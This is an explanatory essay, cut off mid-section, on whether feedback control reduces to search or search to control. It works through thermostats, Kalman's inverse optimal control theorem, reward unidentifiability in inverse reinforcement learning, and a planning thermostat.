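# Does Feedback Control Reduce to Search, or Search to Feedback Control?

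## What search, feedback control and a reduction between them are

Optimisation, in the loose sense common to engineering and the theory of agents, covers any process that reliably produces outcomes ranking high by some standard. A thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. A route planner compares routes between two addresses and returns the quickest. Control theory, a branch of engineering with its own mathematics, developed around devices like the thermostat, while computer science has studied devices like the planner under the name of search. Agent foundations, the field that asks what it is for a thing in the world to have goals and act on them, has to deal with both. Some people who work on these questions suspect that control reduces to search, or that search reduces to control. Judging that suspicion requires knowing how each process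 works and deciding what "reduces to" could mean.

### The feedback loop

Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees on a winter evening. A sensor reads the air in the room: 18.5 degrees. The device subtracts the reading from the setting and gets an error of 1.5 degrees. A rule turns that error into an action. Engineers call the rule a control law, and people who work on learning systems call it a policy. The furnace is the actuator, the part that can push on the temperature, and the room it pushes on is the plant. The room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, and the same rule applies to the new error. With r for the setting, y for the reading and e for the error, a typical law is:

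e = r − y; furnace on if e > 0.5, off if e < −0.5, otherwise unchanged.

Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini (2017), in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of their engineering textbook, start from the same household example. They count the furnace as part of the plant, but this changes only the labeling. In their plot, the temperature climbs a little past the setting, the furnace shuts off, the room cools to a little below the setting, and the cycle repeats. Heat also leaks out through the walls, and someone may open a window. Engineers call such influences disturbances, and the law above does not include them.

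This is feedback because the controller measures the quantity it is trying to control. A heater on a timer does not, and engineers call that open-loop control. Franklin and colleagues compare the two using a simplified car. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each percent of uphill gradient takes off 5, so the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w is the gradient. An open-loop cruise control sets u = r/10, where r is the desired speed. If r is 65 mph, the car does exactly 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% slope. A feedback controller instead sets the throttle from the measured shortfall, u = 10(r − y). Substituting gives y = (100r − 5w)/101, so the same slope slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. The drawback is a small standing error. The car now does about 64.4 mph on the flat, because the throttle would close if there were no shortfall. The controller only multiplies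 the measured shortfall by 10, without measuring the slope or comparing throttle settings.

### Search

A route planner stores the road network as a graph, with places as nodes and the roads between them as links. FutureLearn's teaching material on autonomous vehicles describes the planner's output as a list of the roads and intersections to take. Suppose three routes lead across town, and the planner estimates that they take 34, 29 and 41 minutes. The routes are the candidates, the estimated time is the evaluation, and the output is the 29-minute route. A real network contains far too many routes to list, so planners build candidates piece by piece from the starting point. They evaluate these partial routes as they go, keep the quickest known way to each junction and discard the rest, then output a complete route.

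*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the general pattern. A function f assigns a score to each option in a space, and the task is to find an option that scores highly. This is written arg max f(a), meaning the option a for which f(a) is greatest. For the planner, f is minus the travel time.

Considering a terrible route does the traveller no harm, because the car is still in the drive. The finished list is open-loop in the engineer's sense, because once printed it will not change when the police close a road.

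### Demski's two prototypes

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that these two devices belong to separate clusters that the word "optimisation" conflates. He was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered when a trained neural network is itself an optimiser. They reserved the word for systems that search internally through a space of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Being an optimiser then depends on the algorithm a system runs, whatever its behaviour looks like from outside. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in but is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it is. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this a "very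 mechanistic" way of defining the word and mentioned rivals such as Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a thing has goals if treating it as having them predicts what it does.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, accepted that the definition excludes bottle caps but worried that it also excludes thermostats, growing plants and guided missiles. A missile may even have an explicit target within a simple world-model, an internal structure it can use to predict results before acting. But if it calculates its steering commands from a formula, it does not search, so by that definition it has no goal.

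Demski's prototype of selection is simulated annealing. The algorithm starts from a candidate, such as one setting of all the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and scores it. It then repeatedly makes a small random change and scores the result. It keeps improvements, but it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck on a merely decent candidate. It accepts fewer of these as the run goes on, and at the end it outputs one candidate. Demski notes that such a process can directly instantiate any element of the space. It gets feedback on the quality of each element it tries, and that quality doesn't depend on what it tried before. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way do no harm beyond the computing time they use.

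His prototype of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators and travels exactly one path. It gets partial feedback along the way and full feedback only on the one outcome that occurs, by which point it is too late to act. Each step affects the result and also changes which options remain. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) uses the same picture. A rocket locked on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be. The other paths it might have flown exist only as counterfactuals, as do the actions the controller could have taken in a situation but did not.

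The definitions used from here on are based on these prototypes. Selection, or search, is optimisation that generates or lists candidates, evaluates them and returns one. Feedback control is optimisation that acts on a system repeatedly, with each action depending on what it measures, along the one course of events that happens. Demski did not state the distinction formally. He tried several criteria for the boundary and was not satisfied with any of them.

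The difference shows up when one tries to put a number on optimisation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to ask how small a target a process hits. Rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and divide by the total:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of possibilities at least as good as the outcome achieved)

If only one possibility in a million is at least as good as a given result, that result scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) discusses this figure and raises the question of what would count as a million random tries. For selection there is a fairly good answer: draw settings at random from the space the algorithm searched, score them and count. The question is harder for control. A thermostat produces one temperature record over a winter night, and that record is rare compared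 with those of furnaces that switch on and off at random, but ordinary compared with those of the other thermostats in the street. Nothing in the device determines which comparison to make. Demski makes the general point that someone has to define the counterfactuals and the unoptimised baseline, and often has to infer the objective as well.

Demski and Garrabrant state the difficulty more sharply for an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world. If the agent already knows what it will do, every other action has probability zero, and the probability of any result given such an action is 0/0. Someone who knows the thermostat's law gets the same 0/0 when asking what would happen if the furnace stayed off at 18 degrees. An engineer can disconnect the furnace and watch the room cool. This shows what the room would do, but the alternative comes from the engineer's experiment, not from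 anything the thermostat did.

### The two claims at full strength

The claim that control reduces to search starts from that alternative. At 18.5 degrees the thermostat could leave the furnace off, but it turns it on. According to the argument, it thereby ranks "on" above "off", and it ranks them in the same way for every other reading it can get. Every control law therefore implies a ranking of possible actions, with the action taken first, and acting on a ranking is selecting. The strongest version of the claim is that the ranking produces the action, so that any controller, examined closely enough, works by comparing the things it could do.

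Engineering practice somewhat supports this. Demski observes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program that examines many moves before making one. He also notes that effective controllers very often come out of a search, whether by an engineer, a training algorithm or natural selection. But how something originated is poor evidence about how it works, since the bottle cap also came out of a search and doesn't search.

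The opposite claim, that search reduces to feedback control, starts from the fact that a search takes time and has limited computation. Its choice of the next candidate depends on how earlier ones scored, and it cannot recover an evaluation used on a hopeless candidate. On this view, the scores are measurements, the choice of the next candidate is the action, and the state of the search itself is the plant. The strongest version of the claim is that searching is nothing more than this, so the planner steers towards a good route in the same sense that the missile steers towards heat.

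Ngo also argues that control is more basic than selection, at least in people. A student who wants to run a large company is too far from the goal to steer towards it and has to select among plans, whereas a sitting chief executive mostly keeps a company on course. Ngo suggests that the student's standards for choosing a plan may come from another control process, in which people constantly adjust their lives to maintain a certain picture of themselves. Control would then be the outer loop, although the example alone might suggest that selection is the outer loop and control the inner one. He offers this as an alternative view and gives no experimental evidence for it. Even if he is right, the student still compares plans inside that outer loop.

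Ngo once remarked that evolution searches by iterative control, while humans control by iterative search. A virus under attack survives by mutating in one small response after another, and over a long enough time such responses produce intricate organisms that look as if they had been chosen by comparing a vast number of alternatives. A person crossing a city steers the whole way but uses search to decide where to turn. It seems to me that the remark means each process can be a component of the other, which makes sense only if the two are distinct. People sometimes read it as the stronger claim that they are the same.

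### Three strengths of reduction

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "reduces", which can mean anything from a very weak claim to a very strong one. The following scale, devised for this report, distinguishes these claims.

The weakest grade is *redescription*, in which everything of one kind can be described in the terms of the other. This is easy to do for controllers. If the action the thermostat takes scores 1 and every other action scores 0, the thermostat always picks the best action available. Hubinger and colleagues mention this objective and note that, by the same standard, bricks and bottle caps also have objectives, which are neither interesting nor useful to know. Because this way of scoring fits any behaviour, it gives no information about how a system behaves.

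An *informative redescription* also predicts behaviour in conditions from which it was not constructed. Suppose two people each fit a ranking of a thermostat's actions to a month of records from the same house. One ranks actions by how close they bring the house to 20 degrees, the other by how close they bring the air at the sensor to 20 degrees. Both rankings fit as long as the house warms evenly. If something other than the furnace then heats the sensor, the house ranking predicts that the owner's study will be warm, and the sensor ranking predicts that it will be cold. Franklin and colleagues report such a case. One of them renovated his kitchen and put the new ovens against the wall behind the thermostat, and now he freezes in his study when dinner is baking on a cold day. The sensor ranking predicts this correctly, even though the case was not used to construct it.

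Yudkowsky would require more. On his account, something should be called an optimizer only if stating what it aims at and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what happens, and no simpler description does the job as well. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing useful to the description. The ranking about the sensor may fail this test, since "on when the reading is too low" is shorter and predicts the cold study just as well.

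The strongest grade is *mechanistic reduction*, in which things of one kind work by carrying out the steps of the other. To show that a controller works by search, one has to find something inside it that represents the candidate actions, something that evaluates them, and a comparison that the output depends on. An old wall thermostat has a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes a switch, but nothing in it represents or evaluates a second action. To show that a search works by feedback control, one has to find a measured quantity, a correction that depends on the measurement, and an effect of the correction on what the search measures next.

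Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer belongs at this strongest grade. Behaviour alone cannot show that a system meets it, because a printed table of the quickest routes between every pair of towns gives the same answers as the planner that compiled it, yet does not search. A system that meets the strongest grade does not necessarily meet the middle one. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches internally to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar conditions, but they flag this as an assumption and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

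At this grade, the two reductions also can't both hold for every case unless the same steps count as both search and control. Otherwise, if every controller had a search as a working part and every search had a controller as a working part, a thermostat would contain a search, which would contain a smaller controller, and so on without end. But if the same steps count as both, "search" and "control" are two names for one process, and we have to explain why simulated annealing and the missile looked so different.

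The first step in assessing any claim of reduction is to settle which grade of reduction it requires, because people switch between grades without noticing. For example, someone shows that every controller ranks its actions, using scores of 1 and 0, and then infers that the controller would choose sensibly if given a new action. That inference requires at least an informative reduction, but the proof established only a redescription.

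Once the grade is fixed, the reduction has to be built for a particular system. This means writing down the ranking for a given thermostat, or identifying the sensor, the action and the plant in a given route planner. The test then depends on the grade. A bare redescription only has to be consistent and cover every case. An informative reduction has to be tested under conditions its builder did not use, and preferably compared with the plain control law. Testing a mechanistic reduction requires opening the device or intervening on its parts.

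The last item is a list of what the translation leaves out, even when it succeeds. Describing a thermostat as a ranking of actions no longer shows that it works without predicting what the furnace will do. Similarly, describing a route planner as a steering process makes it easy to miss that the planner can consider a bad route, reject it and return to an earlier one before the car moves.

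## Deriving a ranking of actions from a controller

To reduce control to search, one starts from a control law and looks for a ranking that puts the law's own action first in every situation. Scores of 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other already do this for any rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write these scores as a reward, with π(s) standing for the action that a policy π takes in state s:

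R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Control engineers usually minimise costs and work with actions that are numbers. Let x be the deviation from the target and u the action. The control law u = −kx, where k is the gain, counteracts the deviation in proportion to its size. The cost (u + kx)² is zero when the action follows this law and positive otherwise. With k = 3 and x = 2, the action −6 has a cost of 0, the action −5 has a cost of 1, and doing nothing has a cost of 36. This seems better than scores of 1 and 0 because it grades the actions the controller did not take.

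But the same construction works for any rule u = φ(x), with the cost (u − φ(x))². If k = −3, the rule drives the state away from the target, but the cost (u − 3x)² still ranks its action first. A rule that sets the furnace by the day of the week also yields a ranking if the state includes the day. The construction doesn't use the plant, so it works whether or not the rule controls anything. *Defining optimization*, a research agenda in agent foundations, mentions the parallel argument that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. It concludes that the argument doesn't seriously threaten a definition of optimisation, but that a good definition should make clear why not.

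### Policies that act at random

A policy that varies its action in the same state seems to provide more information for ranking actions. Suppose it takes action A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, so A leads B by 1.25 and B leads C by 0.69. One can read these gaps as differences in value if the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that action's value. Armstrong and Mindermann call an agent that chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, and note that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method of inferring rewards from behaviour, assumes this kind of rationality.

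Other assumptions give different values. If the exponent is twice the value, the gaps shrink to 0.63 and 0.35. If the policy chooses in proportion to value itself, the values are in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1. A footballer who mixes his penalty kicks so that the goalkeeper can't exploit a habit may value all three shots equally, because at equilibrium every shot he uses has the same expected result. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work showing that the exponential assumption can fail for people, whose errors are systematic. Under that assumption, we would infer that someone who makes the same mistake every morning values it.

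For a deterministic controller, the method can't rank the alternatives to the action taken. They all have probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so they all score infinitely far below the action taken. The resulting ranking is the same as scoring the action taken 1 and every other action 0.

### Kalman's theorem

A more demanding approach fixes the permitted costs in advance and asks which laws they can account for. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, posed the question for the RAND Corporation: given an optimal policy, recover the criterion that leads to it. This is inverse optimal control. The following year Rudolf Kalman, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, solved it completely for one class of systems. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, restates the assumptions:

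- The plant is linear, with constant coefficients and a single input: x' = Ax + bu. Here x may be a list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity, and x' is its rate of change.
- The plant is completely controllable, meaning that some input can take it from any state to any other.
- The law is u = −kᵀx, a weighted sum of the state variables with fixed weights, and it is stable, so that every deviation dies out.
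- The cost is xᵀQx + u², added up over an unlimited future. The state term xᵀQx is never negative, and there are no cross terms, that is, no products of a state variable with the action.

Kalman also required the cost to register every motion of the state, which excludes a borderline case that comes up below.

His test uses a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the connection that carries the controller's command to the plant. Feed a sine wave of height 1 and frequency ω into the plant's side of the cut. The state oscillates in response, the controller turns that oscillation into a command, and the command arrives at the other side of the cut as a second wave. The return difference is the wave sent in minus the wave that comes back:

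F(ω) = 1 + kᵀ(iωI − A)⁻¹b.

F is a complex number because the returning wave may lag behind the one sent. Kalman proved that, for the kinds of law and cost described above, a stable law is optimal for some cost if and only if |F(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

When the loop is closed again, a disturbance of size d at the plant's input leaves a net push of d/F after the controller responds. A law that meets the condition therefore never magnifies such a disturbance, whatever its frequency. The proof uses the identity that, for an optimal law, |F|² equals 1 plus a nonnegative contribution from the state cost. Conversely, if |F|² − 1 is never negative for a stable law, one can factor it to recover a suitable Q.

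### A plant with one state

In the plant x' = x + u, any deviation x grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time when u = 0. With the controller u = −kx, the deviation follows x' = (1 − k)x, so it decays to zero only if k is greater than 1. The question is which cost of the form qx² + u² makes a given k optimal.

The rate of change of kx² is 2kx(x + u), and a line of algebra then gives, for every k,

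(k² − 2k)x² + u² = (u + kx)² − d/dt(kx²).

Now add up both sides over time, for any course of action that eventually brings x to zero. The last term contributes k times the square of the starting deviation, which no choice of action can alter. The squared term is zero if u = −kx throughout and positive otherwise. So the law is optimal, among all courses that bring x to zero, for the cost with

q = k² − 2k.

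A gain of 3 gives q = 3. The controller behaves as if a unit of squared deviation cost three times as much as a unit of squared effort, which is sensible. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the plant, but it gives q = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, which means that deviation lowers the total cost. If the controller did nothing, the deviation would grow forever and the total cost would fall without limit. So u = −1.5x is the best choice only when the comparison is limited to courses of action that return the deviation to zero. The aim of returning to zero comes from that restriction rather than from the cost.

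The frequency test agrees. For this plant

|F(ω)|² = 1 + (k² − 2k)/(ω² + 1),

which is at least 1 exactly when q is at least 0. Among the stable laws, that means k ≥ 2. A steady push of size d leaves the plant resting at x = d/2 when k is 3, and at x = 2d when k is 1.5. The borderline law, k = 2, has q = 0, so its cost charges only for effort and doing nothing is free. Kalman's extra requirement excludes it.

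The stability assumption is essential. The law u = x, with k = −1, also gives q = 3 and passes the frequency test by the same margin as u = −3x, but it doubles the deviation's growth rate.

How much the theorem excludes depends on the plant. Yokoyama introduces the optimal regulator with a room that someone wants to hold at 20°C while doors open and shut. A room loses heat by itself, so a simple model is x' = −x + u, where x is now the deviation from 20°C. The same algebra gives q = k² + 2k, which is positive for every positive gain, so the theorem doesn't exclude any heater that responds in proportion to the error. The theorem doesn't cover the household thermostat, because its furnace is either on or off, and near the setting its action depends on whether the furnace was already running. The score of 1 and 0 still fits the thermostat.

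Whether every controller implies a ranking of actions depends on what "implies a ranking" means. If it means that some function of state and action puts the controller's choice first, the claim is true of every controller and therefore empty. A stronger reading is that the controller minimises a sum of nonnegative quadratic penalties on deviation and effort. This would imply, for instance, that the controller never amplifies a steady disturbance at the input, but it is false for some working controllers, such as u = −1.5x. Kalman's theorem can therefore support the stronger claim only for some controllers.

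The identity above shows that the empty cost (u + kx)² and Kalman's cost differ only by the rate of change of kx². The two costs therefore rank all courses of action that start at the same point and end at the target in the same order. The theorem tests whether this ranking could have come from separate costs for being off target and for pushing, but adds no detail to the ranking itself.

### Nonlinear plants and "meaningful" costs

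Moylan and Anderson extended the theory in 1973 to plants of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where the state's effect can be any smooth function. Such a plant has no fixed frequency response, so the condition on the return difference becomes a comparison over time. If the plant starts at its target, then for any input signal u, the total of (u + k(x))² over time must be at least the total of u², where −k(x) is the controller's law. For a linear plant, this amounts to Kalman's condition.

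Engineers had a practical reason to work backwards from a control law to a cost. Starting from the cost requires solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution gives the lowest achievable cost from every state. Kim, Todorovski and Krstić (2025) note in *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* that for a robot arm with more than three degrees of freedom, even storing this solution on a uniform grid takes more than a terabyte. It is often easier to find a control Lyapunov function, which is a function V(x) that is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere, and can be lowered from every other state by some action. The designer builds a law that lowers V and then finds a cost for which that law is optimal.

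In an influential version from 1996, Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović gave a formula that picks, at each state, the smallest action that makes V fall at a required rate. For the plant x' = x + u with V = x², requiring V to fall at a rate of at least x² means that 2x(x + u) must be at most −x². The smallest action that achieves this is u = −1.5x, so the law that failed Kalman's test still solves an optimisation problem at every instant. Sontag's formula is a well-known control law that an engineer can evaluate directly, with no optimisation while the system runs. *Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs* (Li, Sun and Weiland, 2024) shows that it also solves a problem of this type for a suitable choice of the required rate.

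Kim and colleagues attribute to Kalman a recipe for turning such a law into an optimal one, which is to stabilise the plant and then at least double the gain. Stabilising this plant takes a gain above 1, so doubling the gain puts it above 2, where q is positive. For example, doubling u = −1.5x gives u = −3x, with q = 3. Optimality is useful even to an engineer who doesn't care about the cost, because the doubled law still stabilises the plant if the actuator turns out to be half as strong as expected. Kim and colleagues call this tolerance, the gain margin, the key practical benefit of the approach.

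They also define a *meaningful* cost as one that is zero when the state and the control are both zero, and positive otherwise. This rules out −0.75x² + u², and also (u + kx)², which is zero at x = 1 when u = −k. Their own plant is a unicycle that has to park at a given position and heading. It has no drift, meaning that it stays put when nobody pedals or steers. For such a plant, they find that every positive gain in their simplest family of laws is optimal for a meaningful quadratic cost. Likewise, on the plant x' = u, q comes out as k², so every stable linear law is optimal for a meaningful cost.

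The definition does not require the charge for effort to be quadratic, and this makes a large difference. Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, let the designer choose the charge for effort, γ(|u|), and derive the rest. Starting from a stabilising law, they calculate how far each action must be enlarged to become optimal. The enlargement is the inverse of the function

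Θ(s) = s − γ(s)/γ'(s).

For γ = s² this is s/2, so the action doubles, as in Kalman's recipe. For γ = s⁴ it is 3s/4, so the action grows by only a third. On the plant x' = x + u, a fourth-power penalty on effort therefore makes any gain above 4/3 optimal. The rejected law u = −1.5x is optimal for the cost 1.6875x⁴ + u⁴, which is meaningful by the definition of Kim and colleagues. As the power rises, the threshold falls towards 1, so every stable linear law on this plant minimises some meaningful cost. The designer still chooses only the penalty on effort, and the algebra then determines the penalty on deviation, which is why Krstić and Bhan call their method "half-direct-optimal".

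*Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends the method to systems whose inputs must stay positive. The neutral input is then 1 instead of 0, and the natural opposite of an input is its reciprocal, so the opposite of 2 is 1/2 instead of −2. The cost of an input can differ from the cost of its reciprocal.

Discounting also widens the class. Suppose later costs count for less, shrinking at a rate ρ per unit of time. On the plant x' = x + u, the implied state cost becomes q = k² − (2 − ρ)k. With ρ = 1, the gain 1.5 gives a positive q of 0.75. With ρ = 1.5, the gain 0.9 gives q = 0.36, although the deviation then grows by about 10% per unit of time. So a law can be optimal for a reasonable-looking cost and still not control the plant, because heavy discounting gives little weight to the damage that comes late. *Discounted LQR* (2025) studies the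 same problem for plants that move in discrete steps. In one of its examples, the optimal law fails to stabilise the plant when each step's costs count for between 2% and 12% of the previous step's.

For x' = x + u, the laws that qualify under each class of costs are these:

| Costs permitted | Laws u = −kx that minimise one of them |
|---|---|
| qx² + u², with q > 0 | k > 2 |
| qxᵐ + uᵐ, with q > 0 and any even m | k > 1, which is every stable law |
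| qx² + u² discounted at rate 1.5, with q > 0 | k > 0.5, including some laws under which x grows |
| Any function of x and u together | every k |

In the second row, calling a linear law optimal means only that it stabilises the plant. That is useful to know, but an engineer can already determine it by checking the sign of 1 − k.

### One law, many costs

More than one cost function can fit the same controller. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, derives equations for all the cost functions for which a given control law is optimal. For linear plants with quadratic costs of Kalman's form, he finds that the state cost is unique only when there are as many inputs as state variables and the inputs act independently. The plant x' = x + u meets these conditions, but most machines don't because they have more state variables than motors.

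An example due to Suga, which Yokoyama reports, shows what goes wrong. A cart has position y₁ and velocity y₂, and the controller sets its acceleration u. The law u = −y₁ − √3·y₂ is optimal for the cost

y₁² + a·y₁y₂ + y₂² + u²

whatever the number a. The reason is that y₂ is the rate of change of y₁, so a·y₁y₂ is the rate of change of ½a·y₁². Over any journey that ends at the target, it adds up to a constant fixed by the starting position. Yokoyama complains that Suga's costs need not be nonnegative and that the examples tend to be unrealistic. This is fair for large values of a, but for a between −2 and 2 the cost is never negative. With a = 1.9, a cart one unit from the target and moving away at speed 1 incurs a state charge of 3.9, while one moving back at the same speed incurs 0.1. With a = −1.9 the charges are the other way round. The same controller is optimal in both cases, so nothing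 in its behaviour shows which of the two situations is the worse one to be in.

Engineers call costs that yield the same control law equivalent performance indices. Casti credits Jameson and Kreindler (1973) with the precise conditions on the law and the inputs under which suitable solutions exist. His *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to yield the same law when the plant is fixed. If cross terms are allowed, different costs can be equivalent even with a single state variable. *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* (2026) uses the plant x' = x + u and the coefficients of the cost 6x² + 6xu + u². The first two terms add up to the rate of change of 3x², so among trajectories that return to zero, this cost yields the same law as u²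 alone, namely u = −2x.

Equivalent indices of this sort at least rank the actions available to a controller from its current state in the same order. Other costs that fit the same law can differ even on that. The law u = −3x minimises 3x² + u², and it also minimises 135x⁴ + u⁴. Suppose that at x = 1 the controller either does nothing for a moment or pushes twice as hard as the law requires, then returns to the law. Under the quadratic cost, each mistake has an excess cost of 9 per unit of time. Under the fourth-power cost, the excess is 243 for doing nothing and 891 for the double push. A control law therefore determines which action ranks first, but the order of the others depends on the chosen class of costs.

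The same difficulty appears in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In their setting each state carries a reward, and a policy is optimal if its actions lead to expected futures at least as good as those of any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because all futures are then equally good and all actions tie for first. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This picks out a more useful reward, but the investigator chooses to prefer a wide margin and does not infer that preference from the behaviour.

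All these results assume that the controller pursues its goal well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy, however badly. An observer who knows the full policy has to infer both parts from it. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

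For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, three of the resulting pairs of reward and planner are especially simple. In the first, the reward is 1 for what the thermostat does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the best action. In the second, the reward is the negative of the first, and the planner picks the worst action. In the third, there are no preferences, and the planner always outputs the thermostat's control law. All three pairs turn the furnace on and off at the same times.

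Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours such pairs, even though they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that yields the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the degenerate pairs contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person, with plausible goals and a catalogue of biases, contains more. A pair with the reward reversed is about as simple as the original, because producing it takes only two minus signs. They call these results semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Their argument assumes only that a reasonable language can express operations such as "take the negative" briefly, which is hard to deny.

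If an agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments can narrow down its reward, apart from harmless changes of scale. If its competence is unknown, more observation doesn't help, because every new observation fits the reversed pair as well as the original. Acting on the inferred reward is therefore risky. Applying a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a helper follows, its shortfall under some reward compatible with the evidence is at least half the worst possible.

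They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from behaviour. Kalman's theorem makes a strong one by assuming that the controller minimises its cost. Without it, u = −3x could equally describe a device that prefers high values of 3x² + u² and always picks the worst action by that standard. Both accounts describe only what the controller does, not whether any ranking exists inside it.

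## Testing whether a controller uses such a ranking

A ranking may fit a controller's behaviour even if the controller doesn't use it. To find out whether a controller uses a ranking, an investigator can examine the steps it carries out, change what its actions do, look for a world-model inside it, or compare statistical explanations of its behaviour. Only examining the steps answers the question directly. The other tests are useful when nobody can open the controller, but each can give the wrong answer.

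### Inspecting the steps

Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat* (1996), designed a heating controller that compares its options. Every ten minutes, it decides whether a furnace should be on or off by listing all 4,096 on-off sequences for the next twelve decisions and estimating what each would cost over those two hours. It carries out the first decision of the cheapest sequence, then takes a new temperature reading ten minutes later and starts again. The cost is the price of the gas plus a dollar value for discomfort, which counts only when someone is home. A neural network and a look-up table predict whether anyone will be home.

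The controller also has a simple model of the house. With the values Mozer and colleagues give and freezing weather outside, ten minutes of heating takes a room from 18 degrees to 18.8, and ten minutes without heating takes it to 17.5. The target is 22.5 degrees. Suppose someone is at home all evening and comfort has the lower of the two weights they tried. Over the first ten minutes, heating costs about 17 cents, 12 of them for gas, while leaving the furnace off costs about 12 cents in discomfort, so a planner that looked only one step ahead would leave it off. But over two hours, never heating costs about $4, while the best sequences start heating at once and cost less than $1, so the Neurothermostat turns the furnace on.

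An ordinary thermostat with the same target also turns the furnace on, because 18 is less than 22.5. It makes one comparison, between a reading and a setting, and stores no gas price. The Neurothermostat has all the parts that a mechanistic reduction requires. To confirm that its output depends on comparing costs, an investigator can multiply its stored gas price by twenty. The furnace then stays off.

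In simulations with several months of real occupancy records, the Neurothermostat cost $6.77 a day at the lower comfort weight, while three ordinary policies on the same furnace cost between $7.49 and $8.12. The Neurothermostat had an exact model of the simulated house, an advantage no controller has in a real house. Engineers have since tried the approach in occupied buildings. Pike's *Let go of the thermostat* reports a demonstration in an all-electric house. *AI-Based Predictive Controller for Residential Heat Pumps* describes a season-long trial in which a neural network forecasts the indoor temperature and an optimiser chooses the temperature of the heating water.

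Lower bills are not evidence of search, though, because engineers sometimes run such a planner offline and train a neural network to imitate its decisions. The network saves nearly as much money without examining any sequences. Inspecting the planner would then be misleading, because the installed controller is the network.

The results of inspection are also unclear when a controller optimises by algebra. Suppose the next deviation will be x + u and the cost is (x + u)² + u². A controller could score a thousand values of u and keep the best. It could also set the derivative of the cost to zero and solve, which gives u = −x/2, or multiply x by −1/2 because an engineer did the algebra beforehand. All three methods produce the same actions, up to rounding. Only the first is search by the definition used here, because the other two never evaluate more than one action. The second still optimises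 while it runs, because it uses the cost function to solve for u.

An engineer who replied to Demski's essay on selection and control argued that search is a fallback for people who have not solved the control problem. Demski had written that a search becomes a pure control process as evaluating candidates becomes infeasible, which makes control sound like the fallback. The engineer gave the example of a Jacuzzi at 60°F whose owner wants it at 102°F. He said no pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm. He compared search to approximating an integral by adding up thin trapezoids, and control theory to working out the integral exactly.

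Demski replied that this overstates the role of ignorance. Search works best when the situation is well understood, as in chess, where the rules are known and nothing is hidden. Someone who knows little about a problem can't design an optimal controller or set up a good search. The engineer admitted that he had just fixed an overshooting actuator by trying different settings for two minutes, because the mathematics would have been tedious.

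I think the engineer is right about the Jacuzzi but wrong to generalise from it. One of its two actions always moves the water towards the target, and his example ignores the cost of heating. The Neurothermostat has to balance the cost of gas against the comfort of someone who may be about to leave, and there is no equally obvious rule for doing so. A chess player can know everything about a problem and still have no usable formula for the best move. But if the engineer is even partly right, the comparison of options for many well-designed controllers was finished before they were switched on, and it is a mistake to expect a search inside them.

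### Changing the consequences

If nobody can open the device, an investigator can change what its actions do. Suppose someone rewires the furnace so that it removes heat as fast as it used to supply it. The room is at 18 degrees, so the ordinary thermostat turns the furnace on. Ten minutes later the room is at 16.2, even further below the setting, so the furnace stays on. By the same model of the house, the room is at about −1 degrees after two hours, compared with 12.8 if the furnace had stayed off.

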